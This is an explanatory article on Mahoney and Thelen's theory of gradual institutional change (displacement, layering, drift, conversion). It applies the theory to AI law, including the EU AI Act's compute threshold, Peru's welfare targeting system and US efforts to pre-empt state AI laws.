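# Layering, drift and conversion: gradual institutional change in AI governance

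## The four kinds of gradual change and where the theory came from

Gradual institutional change is the slow alteration of lasting rules or their effects. Political scientists call any lasting set of formal or informal rules that structures behaviour an "institution", so laws, treaties and regulatory schemes all count. The theory of gradual change tries to explain how a law's effects can change when nobody has replaced the law.

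*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010), the standard statement of the theory, opens with the British House of Lords. The chamber grew out of informal consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century, and by the early nineteenth its members held their seats by inheritance. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it, but later Labour governments never did, despite several chances. A Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and around 2000 a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members. By then the former assembly of aristocrats was becoming a notable defender of civil liberties. No single reform accounts for this, and there was no one moment when a new House replaced the old one.

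### Stability and shocks

The theory comes from historical institutionalism, which explains institutions by the conflicts that made them and the power they distribute. *Shift Happens*, an overview of Kathleen Thelen's work, traces the school's introduction to political science to a 1992 volume she edited with Sven Steinmo and Frank Longstreth. For a long time, historical institutionalists were better at explaining why institutions last than why they change. When they did explain change, they mostly relied on punctuated equilibrium, in which outside shocks occasionally interrupt long periods of stability. In a "critical juncture" such as a revolution or a defeat in war, the usual constraints loosen, political actors choose new institutions, and the choice locks in for decades.

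Other schools had the same difficulty for different reasons. Sociological institutionalists treat institutions as scripts that people follow more or less without thinking. This makes it hard to explain why anyone would stop, so they tend to trace new scripts to outside sources. Rational-choice theorists treat an institution as an equilibrium, in which each person's behaviour is the best response to everybody else's. Avner Greif and David Laitin concluded that change in such an institution must come from outside. They then tried to soften this conclusion by allowing that an institution can slowly alter the conditions that sustain it. Mahoney and Thelen object that this does not let scholars tell in advance which conditions those will be.

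Streeck and Thelen set out to break with this picture in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), a collection of studies of rich democracies. They argued in the book's *Introduction* that scholars without a concept for slow but far-reaching change either understate it or record it as minor adjustment that keeps the existing system running. They proposed separating the pace of a change from its result, in a scheme that Thelen reprints in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies* (2009). Abrupt change can end in breakdown and replacement, the case scholars usually studied, or the old order can survive the upheaval and return. Incremental change can reproduce an institution by adapting it, or it can end in what Streeck and Thelen call gradual transformation, which the literature had no tools to analyze.

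Thelen's main evidence is the German system of vocational training. An authoritarian government laid its foundation with an 1897 law meant to support independent artisans as a counterweight to the workers' movement, which was then revolutionary. The original scheme gave no role to industry or unions, but by the late twentieth century the system had become central to the partnership between unions and employers. In between, Germany lost two world wars, was occupied by foreign powers and changed regime several times, but the most important revisions to the training system took place outside those upheavals.

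The German case is good evidence against the idea that large changes need large shocks, because Germany had more shocks than most countries and the older model should work best there. It is weaker evidence about how common gradual transformation is, because it covers only one country. Thelen herself counts the collapse of political institutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe as a real case of sudden replacement.

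### From five kinds to four

Most of the labels are older than the typology. Thelen credits "layering" to Eric Schickler's 2001 book on the development of the US Congress, and she used both "layering" and "conversion" in a 2003 essay. The exact origins are a little unclear. Van der Heijden finds the idea of distinct modes of change already in Thelen's work of the 1990s in *A short history of studying incremental institutional change* (2010), and he traces sixty years of the concept of layering in a later review, *Institutional Layering* (2011).

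The term "drift" comes from Jacob Hacker. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) asks why American families were bearing more and more economic risk on their own even though most public social programmes had survived the conservative attacks of the previous decades. Hacker used "drift" for a change in what a policy does without much change in its structure. In the early 1990s, for instance, private health benefits were reaching fewer Americans, and opponents defeated a campaign to extend coverage. A scholar who looked only for laws that cut programmes would miss this defeat, but Hacker counts it as a political event with large consequences for the scope of American social policy. He grants that some drift is inadvertent, but argues that much of it is the work of people who could not repeal a programme and found it enough to stop others from updating it.

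Hacker's article already discussed drift, conversion and layering together. Streeck and Thelen's 2005 list included those three plus displacement and exhaustion. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a blog summary of their chapter, describes displacement as the slow rise of a subordinate institution at the expense of a dominant one, as when governments in the 1980s activated market principles that had previously played a minor role. Exhaustion, in the same summary, happens to an institution that contains the seeds of its own destruction, and Marx's account of capitalism is the obvious model.

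Later studies have made modest use of exhaustion. *Liberalization by Exhaustion*, an article on German welfare and vocational training, defines it more precisely as a process in which an institution overextends its resources and the strain turns a consensual relationship between the state, employers and unions into a conflict. *Through Thelen's Lens*, a study of more than a hundred years of Dutch construction regulation, still uses all five kinds.

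Mahoney and Thelen's chapter lists only four kinds, although they present the list as following the one from 2005. They left out exhaustion, probably because they define each kind by what happens to the rules, and exhaustion is a claim about causes. A scheme that has overspent might be replaced by new rules, which they would call displacement, or stay unreformed while changing circumstances undermine it, which they would call drift. They also widened displacement from the slow process described in 2005 to cover, by 2010, any replacement of old rules with new ones, including sudden replacement during a revolution.

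### The four kinds

The definitions are short. Displacement is the removal of existing rules and the introduction of new ones. Layering is the introduction of new rules on top of or beside old ones, which stay in force. Drift is "the changed impact of existing rules due to shifts in the environment", and conversion is "the changed enactment of existing rules due to their strategic redeployment". Mahoney and Thelen sort the four with a table of yes-or-no answers:

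| Kind of change | Are the old rules removed? | Are they neglected? | Does their impact or enactment change? | Do new rules come in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Layering | No | No | No | Yes |
| Drift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conversion | No | No | Yes | No |

The dashes presumably mean that a question about the old rules no longer applies once those rules are gone. The "No" for layering on changed impact or enactment is harder to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, where Mahoney and Thelen write that new rules change the way the original ones structure behaviour. Perhaps that question covers only changes that happen without any new rule. In *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, van der Heijden and Kuhlmann list unclear concepts among the three main criticisms they found in the literature of 2005 to 2015. Unclear concepts cause the most trouble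 when somebody has to classify an actual law.

Mahoney and Thelen's example of slow displacement is China, where market institutions competed with state-controlled ones rather than supplementing them. As more people defected to the market, the state-controlled institutions eroded. People who did badly under the old system often introduce its competitor, and displacement succeeds only if the old system's supporters cannot stop the defections.

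The example of layering is school vouchers, which give families public money to spend at a school of their choice. A legislature can add vouchers to an existing school system without changing anything else, so neighbourhood schools and the local taxes that fund them continue as before. Mahoney and Thelen expect the addition to interfere with both over time because vouchers follow a different logic. They present this as likely but cite no data for it. The political mechanism is still plausible. Challengers too weak to rewrite the original rules may be able to add to them, and defenders who can protect the core rules often cannot block these additions, which may be small individually but amount to a large change together.

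Drift is easiest to see in electoral districts, because its effect can be calculated. In an invented example, a law gives one seat to each of two districts with 100,000 voters each. People then move to the city, and one district grows to 300,000 voters while the law stays the same. A vote there now carries a third of the weight of a vote in the other district. The smaller district has a quarter of the voters but elects half of the members.

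Something close to this happened in Japan. As the country urbanised, the Liberal Democratic Party actively neglected to move seats in the Diet, the national parliament, towards the cities, and this helped it to stay dominant. Drift in the full sense of the table requires such neglect as well as the population movement. Somebody could have redrawn the districts, and politicians who resisted doing so promoted a change in outcomes by doing nothing. Galvin and Hacker (2019), who studied American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, argue that drift also creates new interests and alliances, which both respond to the disruption and are constrained by it.

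Conversion also leaves the rules formally unchanged, but people deliberately exploit an ambiguity in them. Mahoney and Thelen's example is the YMCA (Young Men's Christian Association), which began with a primarily religious mission. Over a long period, as society became more secular, new leaders came to power within it and turned it towards broader community work, without needing to found a new association.

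A German example from Thelen is closer to legal practice than the YMCA. German law reserves wages for industry-wide bargaining between unions and employers. A works council, the employees' elected body in a single plant, may depart from the result only if this is "to the benefit of the worker". The rule therefore allowed higher pay and ruled out concessions. Employers went to court to argue that, with unemployment high, lower pay in return for a job guarantee was also a benefit. If they had won, they could have used a clause that protected centralised bargaining to break it up, without any change to the statute's wording. The unions had so far prevailed when Thelen wrote in 2009, so this attempt at conversion had not succeeded.

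### Why an unchanged rule can have new effects

The typology depends on Mahoney and Thelen's view of institutions as instruments that distribute power and resources. Almost any rule benefits some people more than others, and many rules exist for that purpose. Because the people a rule disadvantages may continue to oppose it, the rule does not sustain itself. Its supporters have to keep mobilising political backing and ensure that ambiguities are resolved in their favour. If they stop, or fail to keep up with events, drift can begin without anyone voting against the rule.

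No drafter can make a rule precise enough for every situation that will arise. Franklin Roosevelt had American workers pay contributions towards their own public pensions partly to keep populists from expanding the programme recklessly. Alan Jacobs shows, in a study that Mahoney and Thelen discuss, that the same provision years later protected the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it. Compromise also makes rules less precise, because parties who disagree about goals can often agree on wording that each interprets differently.

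The people who apply a rule are also often different from the people who wrote it. In the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to fight discrimination at work, but more or less deliberately gave it weak powers. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts read the law broadly. According to the political scientist Robert Lieberman, the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

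Thelen contrasts this view with theories that do not distinguish an institution from the behaviour under it. If the handshake is the institution, there is no gap between rule and practice for anyone to exploit, and change has to come from outside. Her argument is persuasive for laws, whose text people can compare with practice. It probably matters less for rules that mainly coordinate, such as which side of the road to drive on, where few people would gain from a different reading. Thelen holds that a focus on power is more useful for explaining change, though she does not reject the coordinating view of institutions. She and Mahoney also predict which of the four kinds of change will occur from how strong a rule's defenders are and how much room the rule leaves to those who apply it.

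Legislatures wrote much of the law on liability, copyright and discrimination with human authors and decision-makers in mind, but AI systems now produce works and make decisions that fall under it. The effects of these laws may change without amendment, either because legislators don't update them for AI or because courts, agencies and companies find new uses for them.

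## How to tell which kind of change a law is undergoing

Drift and conversion can be hard to tell apart from a statute's text, because the wording stays the same whether legislators have neglected the law or courts have turned it to a new use. Much of the evidence for drift is also something that didn't happen, such as an amendment that nobody proposed. *Reassessing Policy Drift* (Waddan, Béland and Rocco, 2015) warns that such inaction is hard to see, which makes empirical work on drift demanding.

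The procedure below combines Mahoney and Thelen's yes-or-no questions with later research on drift. The theorists do not lay it out in this form.

1. Name the exact rule, and say whether the claim concerns one article, a whole statute or a regime of several laws.
2. Fix a baseline: what the rule did, and for whom, at a stated date.
3. Compare the old and new texts. If new rules have replaced old ones, the change is displacement. If they have joined old ones that remain in force, it is layering.
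4. If the text is the same, find out whether circumstances moved or somebody put the rule to a new use.
5. Check that the rule's effect changed at all. Officials may be applying it as usual to new facts, or it may never have covered the matter.

### Level, baseline and text

The same event can be one kind of change for a single rule and another for the body of law it belongs to. From 1976 to 2002 an individual in the United States could give a candidate for federal office at most $1,000, and inflation removed more than two-thirds of the limit's value before Congress indexed it. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023), a study of how drifting laws fare in court, classifies those 26 years as drift. The 2002 reform was displacement for the limit itself, since a new figure replaced the old one, but closer to maintenance for campaign finance law as a whole.

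Some large changes are hard to see without a baseline. In 1934 Congress put a $200 tax on machine guns and certain other firearms, which was worth more than $4,000 in today's money and was enough to stop most people from buying one. In 2023 the tax was still $200, worth about 5% of its original value, and for a long time it had stopped very few buyers. It also matters whom a law affects. American laws that take the vote from people convicted of felonies affected 1.17 million people in 1976 and 6.1 million in 2016, more than a third of them African American. Each convicted person lost the same right as before, but the effect on the electorate was much larger.

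Choosing a baseline is partly a political act. *Litigating Policy Drift* argues that there is no neutral standard for when a law needs updating, because the same law can seem "firm of purpose" to one side and "outdated" to the other. American liberals complain about the frozen minimum wage, and conservatives about civil rights rules that single out particular places for election supervision. The safest baseline is probably a law's measurable effect at a stated date, since the drafters of a compromise may not have shared a purpose.

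A comparison of a law's texts can miss a small change far from the rule in question, even though such a change can matter more than one in the rule itself. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) mentions bills that add the word "content" to the list of outputs in their definition of an AI system. The addition could bring text and image generators under every duty in a statute without changing the articles that impose those duties. Someone who compared only those articles would find no new text and might look for drift or conversion instead.

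### When the text is the same

The wording of a rule is a first clue. Philip Rocco and Chloe Thurston's *From Metaphors to Measures* (2014), an article on observable indicators of gradual change, connects drift with rules written in "plainer, less malleable language". Plain wording leaves little room for interpretation, so if nobody amends the rule, its effects will change as circumstances do. Vaguer wording leaves more room for conversion. Wording only shows which kind of change to look for, and an investigator still has to find out what people did.

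*Litigating Policy Drift* divides rigid rules into two types. In "interval freezing", lawmakers fix a number, such as the federal minimum wage of $7.25, which was set in 2009 and had lost 27.4% of its value by 2022. In "categorical freezing", they fix the boundaries of a group or an activity. Independent contractors, for example, have no right to unemployment benefits in the United States. As companies hired more people as contractors, the safety net covered a smaller share of workers. Drift is easier to measure in the first type, but AI could cause it in either.

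Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, count neglect as drift only when people deliberately hold the rule in place. Drift depends on how sensitive the rule's effects are to context, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update. Their simple example is again the minimum wage. Its value falls as prices rise, Congress did not index it, and raising it takes a new federal law, which opponents can block.

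Scholars disagree about what "deliberately" requires. Shpaizman, in *Policy Drift through Crisis Formation and Attention Shift*, counts a case as drift only if policymakers know that circumstances have changed and opponents block the update. *Policy drift and its reversal*, a study of prescription drug coverage in the United States, also makes blocking part of the definition. Galvin and Hacker find cases with intentional blocking the most interesting, but say that drift can also happen because supporters of an update lack the votes or have other priorities. For laws affected by AI, it seems best to count a case as drift if the people in charge knew of the changed effect, had a workable update available and did not make it, and to record separately whether anyone blocked them.

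Conversion leaves more evidence, because somebody has to argue for the new use. This evidence can be found in court filings, agency guidance and enforcement decisions. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, for example, was a response to business trusts "in restraint of trade". Hacker and colleagues recount how corporations turned the law against labour unions by persuading federal courts that union organising was also "in restraint of trade". Galvin and Hacker acknowledge that the two kinds overlap in many cases.

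Older rules on AI are good candidates for drift. Legislators wrote many of them for predictive systems, which developers train for a single task such as scoring job applicants. An auditor can test such a system on data with known outcomes that the developer held back from training. Generative models learn general patterns, for instance by filling in missing words, and people then adapt them to different tasks. Wang and Barocas argue that an audit of such a model has no obvious target, and that its results can vary a lot with prompts and later training. A company could therefore comply fully with an audit requirement even though regulators learn less from the audit than they used to.

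Liability law may have a similar problem. The developer of a predictive system often works with the customer and knows what the system is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses. Since people are usually liable only for harm they could foresee, the same doctrine may apply to fewer developers. Wang and Barocas base this argument on how the systems and the industry work. Calling either case drift would still require evidence of what the audits or lawsuits used to achieve, and evidence that lawmakers knew of the loss and left the rules alone.

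People subject to a rule sometimes change their behaviour to escape it. Wang and Barocas describe how European legislation on genetically modified crops targeted those made with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can give crops the same commercial traits. The evasion was deliberate, but it was not conversion, because nobody gave the rule a new meaning or purpose. It becomes drift if lawmakers notice it and leave the rule unchanged.

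### Ordinary application and gaps

When a court applies an existing law to AI, the facts are new and the case may be difficult, but the institution changes only if the court alters what the law does or for whom. If an employer screens applicants with a chatbot and a court applies discrimination law to the result, the law protects applicants as it did before. Copyright law also works as it did before if a court applies the ordinary tests for copying to a generated image.

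A gap, unlike drift, is a problem the law never covered. Rules on automated hiring, for example, never protected anyone from biological weapons. If a language model makes such weapons easier to build, those rules still work as well as before, and the problem needs other law. Gaps are harder to distinguish from drift when a law's categories are frozen. A driver for a ride-hailing company who has no unemployment insurance is in a gap that always existed for independent contractors. But as independent contractors grew to as much as 15% of American workers, unemployment insurance covered a smaller share of the workforce, so it is reasonable to speak of drift for the workforce as a whole.

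### A worked example: the AI Act's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though the company may try to rebut the presumption.

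The rule in this example is the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The baseline is the set of capabilities that took that many operations to produce when the Act passed. Assume for illustration that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After *t* years, a model that once took 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take 10<sup>25</sup>/3<sup>*t*</sup>. After two years that is a ninth of the threshold, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A model that would have taken 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the start, five times the threshold, would then take about 5.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the presumption would no longer apply to it even though its capabilities were the same.

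The assumption is close to a published estimate, though not a very recent one. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) used data from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year, with a wide range of about five to fourteen months. Over two years, the compute needed to match a model trained at the threshold would fall to roughly a third of its original level at the slow end of that range and about a twenty-eighth at the fast end. TheCHosen measure was how well models predict text, so the pace for more practical abilities may differ. Falling prices for using AI can't replace this estimate, because they also reflect factors such as cheaper chips, and the Act counts training operations.

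Wang and Barocas expect thresholds of this kind to lose relevance quickly. They also warn that a threshold can cover too many models, including harmless climate models that need a lot of computing power. That objection is weaker for Article 51, which covers only general-purpose models. Wang and Barocas accept that regulators can easily verify a compute threshold and act on it before a model is released. But they would use one only when rules about uses and consequences are impractical, the risk is severe and the benefits outweigh the harms.

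The rule moves in the opposite direction when it is measured against another baseline. The Act's threshold is supposed to indicate "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Leading developers have mostly used better methods to build stronger models, and have also used more computing power. If that continues, models well behind the leaders will cross 10<sup>25</sup> operations too. The unchanged threshold can then, in the same year, cover too few models relative to a fixed level of capability and too many relative to the most advanced models.

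The drafters anticipated this problem. Article 51 provides for the European Commission to amend the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Under the assumption above, the Commission could preserve the original baseline after two years by lowering the threshold to 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. It can also designate a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on criteria such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. Designation doesn't require changing the threshold, but the Commission has to justify it for each model.

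On Hacker and colleagues' three conditions, the threshold's effects depend heavily on context, but its design encourages updating and opponents cannot block an update by doing nothing. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, needs a majority to object to a delegated act. The remaining risk is that the Commission itself does not act.

The Commission had used neither power by July 2025, when its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models repeated the figure of 10<sup>25</sup>. The duties only began to apply that August, so it was too early to call this drift. Any later use is easy to check, because delegated acts appear in the EU's Official Journal and the Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Lowering the number would count as displacement of the threshold but maintenance of the Act. Designating a model would be ordinary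 application, since the Act provides for it.

### Peru's pandemic subsidies

Gualdi and Ong (2025), in *AI drifting and converting emergency policies*, apply the concepts of drift and conversion to a policy that AI administers, rather than a policy that governs AI. Peru's household targeting system, SISFOH, classifies people as "not poor", "poor" or "very poor" using information such as salary, electricity consumption, private health insurance and vehicle ownership. Ministries had used it for years to decide who qualified for welfare. When the COVID-19 lockdowns began, the government used it to choose the recipients of a one-off payment of 380 soles (about US$110) per household, giving priority to poor and very poor households in urban areas. Peru's comptroller reported that errors affected nearly 10% of recipients, with some people receiving money they were not entitled to and others in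 need receiving none.

Gualdi and Ong tested whether AI is a source of drift and whether it is a source of conversion. Their main evidence is six interviews from late 2022 with three former ministers, a former deputy minister and two senior civil servants. They coded the transcripts for signs of drift and conversion, but also allowed for other themes.

The study finds drift in the first payment. The pandemic impoverished many people whom SISFOH, the system for identifying the poor, still listed as "not poor", and officials applied the old categories anyway. Civil servants were used to the system, and changing it would have been expensive because so many programmes depended on it. Conversion came later, when the government extended payments to people such as artists and informal workers. Officials then used SISFOH to find people who were not officially poor but needed money, which the study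 calls "reverse targeting". They continued until coverage was almost universal.

The finding of conversion is fairly convincing because the interviewees describe a deliberate change of purpose. The former deputy minister recalls, "we used SISFOH data to identify the non-poor". In another interview, which fits less well, a former minister explains that officials started from the national identity registry and removed everyone who still had a formal job, a method that does not obviously need SISFOH.

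The evidence for drift is weaker. Policymakers chose to keep the system as it was, which fits Hacker and colleagues' definition of drift. But they designed and delivered the first payment in less than two weeks and then responded to its failures, so one could also call this a short delay in an emergency. It is also hard to tell how much AI mattered, because the study doesn't compare the system with a paper register that every ministry relied on, which might have been just as hard to change.

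The kind of change can also depend on the level examined. The classification system stayed in place, but each new subsidy was added alongside existing measures, so Peru's emergency welfare as a whole looks like layering. Gualdi and Ong report the extra subsidies but set out to look for only two kinds of change, neither of them layering.

### Common errors

The Peruvian case shows how easily an analyst can choose the level that gives the answer they want. They can make the AI Act look out of date by pointing to its unchanged number, or flexible by pointing to the Commission's powers. The best protection is to name the level before looking at the evidence, and to check whether the answer changes one level up or down.

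Another error is to call every delay drift. Legislation takes time, and a law that is a year behind the technology may be in the middle of a normal revision. The claim of drift is stronger if the people in charge had an occasion to update the rule and did not, as when a bill died in committee, a review ended without changes, or a power stayed unused after officials knew that models were falling outside the rule. The rule's effect must also have moved away from the baseline, because leaving a rule alone when it still works is not neglect.

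The last error is to infer intent from outcome. Machine gun buyers gained from the frozen tax of 1934, but that does not prove that anyone planned this in 1934 or that gun owners later kept the tax frozen. *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies* goes further, treating drift as a sequence that no actor intends and who recognises and exploits it as a separate question. *Litigating Policy Drift* suggests that intent is somewhat easier to attribute when lawmakers fix a number, since in ordinary times they can expect inflation and population growth. It is harder to attribute when they fix a category and a new technology later emerges, and politicians who want the result can plausibly deny intending it.

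Direct evidence of intent sometimes exists. Shpaizman studied Israel's assistance to immigrant scientists and found that opponents of an update stirred up a crisis, which made decision-makers focus on defending the existing policy instead of adjusting it. For an AI law, comparable evidence might be a company's lobbying against a lower threshold or a minister's instruction to shelve a review.

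## Predicting which kind of change will occur

Mahoney and Thelen predict how a rule will change from two variables, veto possibilities and discretion. Veto possibilities are the means by which a rule's defenders can block change. They may come from a few powerful opponents of change, or from a political system with many points at which somebody can stop a reform. Discretion is the room a rule leaves to those who interpret and enforce it. For example, a law that pays benefits to people "actively seeking work" leaves officials to decide what counts as seeking.

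| Veto possibilities | Discretion | Expected change | Typical actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low | Layering | Subversives |
| Strong | High | Drift | Parasitic symbionts |
| Weak | Low | Displacement | Insurrectionaries |
| Weak | High | Conversion | Opportunists |

Mahoney and Thelen define types of actors by whether they want to preserve a rule and whether they obey it. These types are roles, and one person can play different roles towards different rules.

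### The reasoning behind the table

Displacement is the simplest case. Insurrectionaries openly want to get rid of the rule and don't always obey it. If the rule leaves little room for interpretation, they gain nothing by working within it, and if its defenders are weak, they can replace it.

When a rule's defenders are weak but the rule is open to interpretation, using it is easier than fighting it. Opportunists do not much care whether the rule survives, so they convert it when that suits them. In 1982 a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. Employers exploited ambiguities in the laws to set up company-level forms of representation that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker.

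Strong defenders can protect a rule's text, but they often cannot stop others from adding to it. Social Democrats across Europe prevented conservatives from dismantling public pensions, but not from placing voluntary private pensions beside them. Mahoney and Thelen associate layering with subversives, who want to replace an institution but follow its rules while they wait. Under authoritarian rule in Brazil, supporters of municipal health care worked inside the centralised system and built local services on different principles. These became the basis of the later universal system.

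The argument for drift is less obvious. Mahoney and Thelen assume that strong defenders can block a new interpretation of a rule as well as its repeal, which rules out conversion. But a rule needs active maintenance when circumstances change, which the power to block others does not provide. Discretion matters because lax enforcement can widen the gap between the rule and what people do. Parasitic symbionts exploit this gap, since they depend on the rule's survival but profit from violating its purpose. In Kenya, con men relied on people's trust in a new system of land registration to sell them forged land documents, and each fraud weakened that trust. Politicians neglected the problem and traded protection of property for political support.

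### A test on European product law

A fair test requires scoring the two variables before looking at the outcome. One case is the European Union's safety laws for products such as machinery and medical devices, as they stood before the AI Act. Amending them requires a proposal from the European Commission and agreement from the Parliament and the Council, so veto possibilities are strong. The laws set broad safety requirements, but manufacturers mostly follow detailed technical standards, which suggests low discretion. The model therefore predicts layering.

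The score for discretion is disputable. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?* (2016), points out that discretion is hard to measure unless a rule sets a precise number, such as a minimum wage. Someone who looked only at the broad requirements could score discretion as high and predict drift.

The outcome was layering. The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if the older product law requires an outside safety assessment of the system itself or of a product in which it is a safety component. The manufacturer must meet the Act's requirements as well as those of the product law, which stays in force. The extra requirements deal with problems such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. Manufacturers may include the new checks in the risk management they already do.

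The actors fit the prediction less well. Legislators presented the Act as a complement to product law, and there is little sign that they were subversives hoping to replace it. A simpler explanation is that product law lacked rules for these problems and legislators added some.

The later amendments allow a second test, with the AI Act's own requirements as the target. The legislative procedure is the same, so the veto score is again strong. Discretion is fairly low because the Act lists duties in detail and fixes their start dates. The prediction is again layering.

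The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains several kinds of change:

- It postpones the requirements for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The requirements for other high-risk uses move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For the dates themselves, this is displacement.
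- It takes machinery out of the direct reach of most of the Act. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery law instead, to apply by 2 August 2028. This displaces the Act's rules for one sector, but adds a layer to machinery law.
- It allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's duties where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.
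- It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, subject to conditions on what providers intended or failed to prevent. This is layering.

The model did only moderately well here, because most of the changes to the product requirements replaced or removed existing rules. The veto score was probably the problem. Hacker, drawing on the political scientist George Tsebelis, notes that policy is more stable when the actors who must agree hold positions that are far apart, as well as when there are many of them. Parliament and Council both wanted a delay, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. To predict displacement, the model would have to score the vetoes as weak based on the positions the two bodies held before the vote, since a score chosen afterwards is not a prediction.

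### A test on American federal law

In the United States, a bill must pass the House and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes, and it usually needs the president's approval. Veto possibilities are therefore strong. The general statutes that apply to AI tend to use broad language, so discretion is high. The model predicts drift when strong veto possibilities and high discretion occur together.

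Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, compares this with earlier attempts at a federal privacy law. Both parties supported some kind of privacy law, but they could not agree on liability or on how far it should override state law. So far, conditions in Congress seem to favour drift.

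But courts have applied older statutes to AI. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and was rejected each time. He sued Workday for discrimination instead of suing the employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers an employer's "agent", and in July 2024 a federal judge in California let part of his case proceed on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating the rejection of candidates to it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had filed a brief supporting that reading. The ruling did not decide whether Workday discriminated, but if that reading survives, it extends the Act to companies that sell hiring software, which is closer to conversion than to drift.

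The same discretion can also weaken a law. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about "disparate impact", in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another. Lawsuits over hiring software rely heavily on this theory. Mahoney and Thelen similarly describe how results under the same workplace safety and union organising laws differed greatly from one president to the next.

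The difficulty goes beyond one lawsuit, because two of Mahoney and Thelen's examples of creative reinterpretation are American. They are the affirmative action regime built by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the courts, and the commerce clause of the Constitution, a single line that gives Congress power over trade among the states. Reformers used the clause to support labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s, and since the 1990s a conservative Supreme Court has used it to limit Congress. The Constitution is among the hardest texts to amend and among the most open to interpretation, and under those conditions the model predicts drift rather than reinterpretation.

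### Hacker's earlier table

Mahoney and Thelen adapted their table from one Hacker published in 2004. His variables, which are similar to theirs, are how strongly the political system favours the status quo and how hard it is to convert a policy from within. Conversion is hard when officials have little discretion and a strong coalition supports the policy.

| Barriers to formal change | Discretion | Prediction in 2004 | Prediction in 2010 |
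|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Conversion | Drift |
| High | Low | Drift | Layering |
| Low | High | Revision | Conversion |
| Low | Low | Layering | Displacement |

The two tables differ in every row, although "revision" overlaps with displacement because it includes replacing a policy. Hacker's table does better on the American cases, predicting conversion for the Civil Rights Act and the commerce clause, and drift for the federal minimum wage. Mahoney and Thelen's does better on European product law, where legislators with many vetoes between them added a layer. Hacker could reply that a legislature able to pass the AI Act did not face high barriers, but he would again be inferring the barriers from the outcome.

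The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about what a veto covers. Hacker assumes that vetoes stop legislation, and that people who cannot get a new law look for new ways to interpret the old one. Mahoney and Thelen assume that vetoes also stop new interpretations. They allow that an actor may hold a veto over one institution and not another, so they could answer that opponents of civil rights were strong in Congress but weak in the courts. That answer is convincing for the 1960s, but it requires analysts to score the power to block amendments separately from the power to block interpretations.

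With that correction, the two tables are easier to reconcile. An open law that nobody can amend tends towards conversion if nobody can block a new reading of it, and towards drift if somebody can. For AI, this suggests that conversion is more likely under statutes that private people can enforce in court, because no agency head can stop every lawsuit. Drift is more likely under statutes that only an agency can enforce. The Workday case fits this pattern, but a single case at an early stage is weak evidence.

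### The attempts to override state AI laws

Congress has not passed a general AI law, but states have been passing their own, and some members of Congress want to override ("pre-empt") them. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November Republicans were seeking support for similar language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump then warned states not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026).

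Later proposals to override state AI laws offered more in exchange. A House draft by a Republican and a Democrat would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Both were still proposals in mid-September 2026, when *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but that a quick result was unlikely. The barriers that stop Congress from regulating AI have also stopped it from overriding state laws.

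The kind of change would depend on the version. The Senate draft would displace state laws and add a layer to federal law. A moratorium without new federal rules would more likely lead to drift. Hacker's article describes a close precedent. In 1974, a little-noticed clause in a federal law on employee benefits barred states from regulating health plans that employers paid for directly, and companies rushed to set up such plans. As the number of uninsured Americans grew, the clause increasingly hindered states that tried to respond, and employers who liked it only had to stop Congress from revising it.

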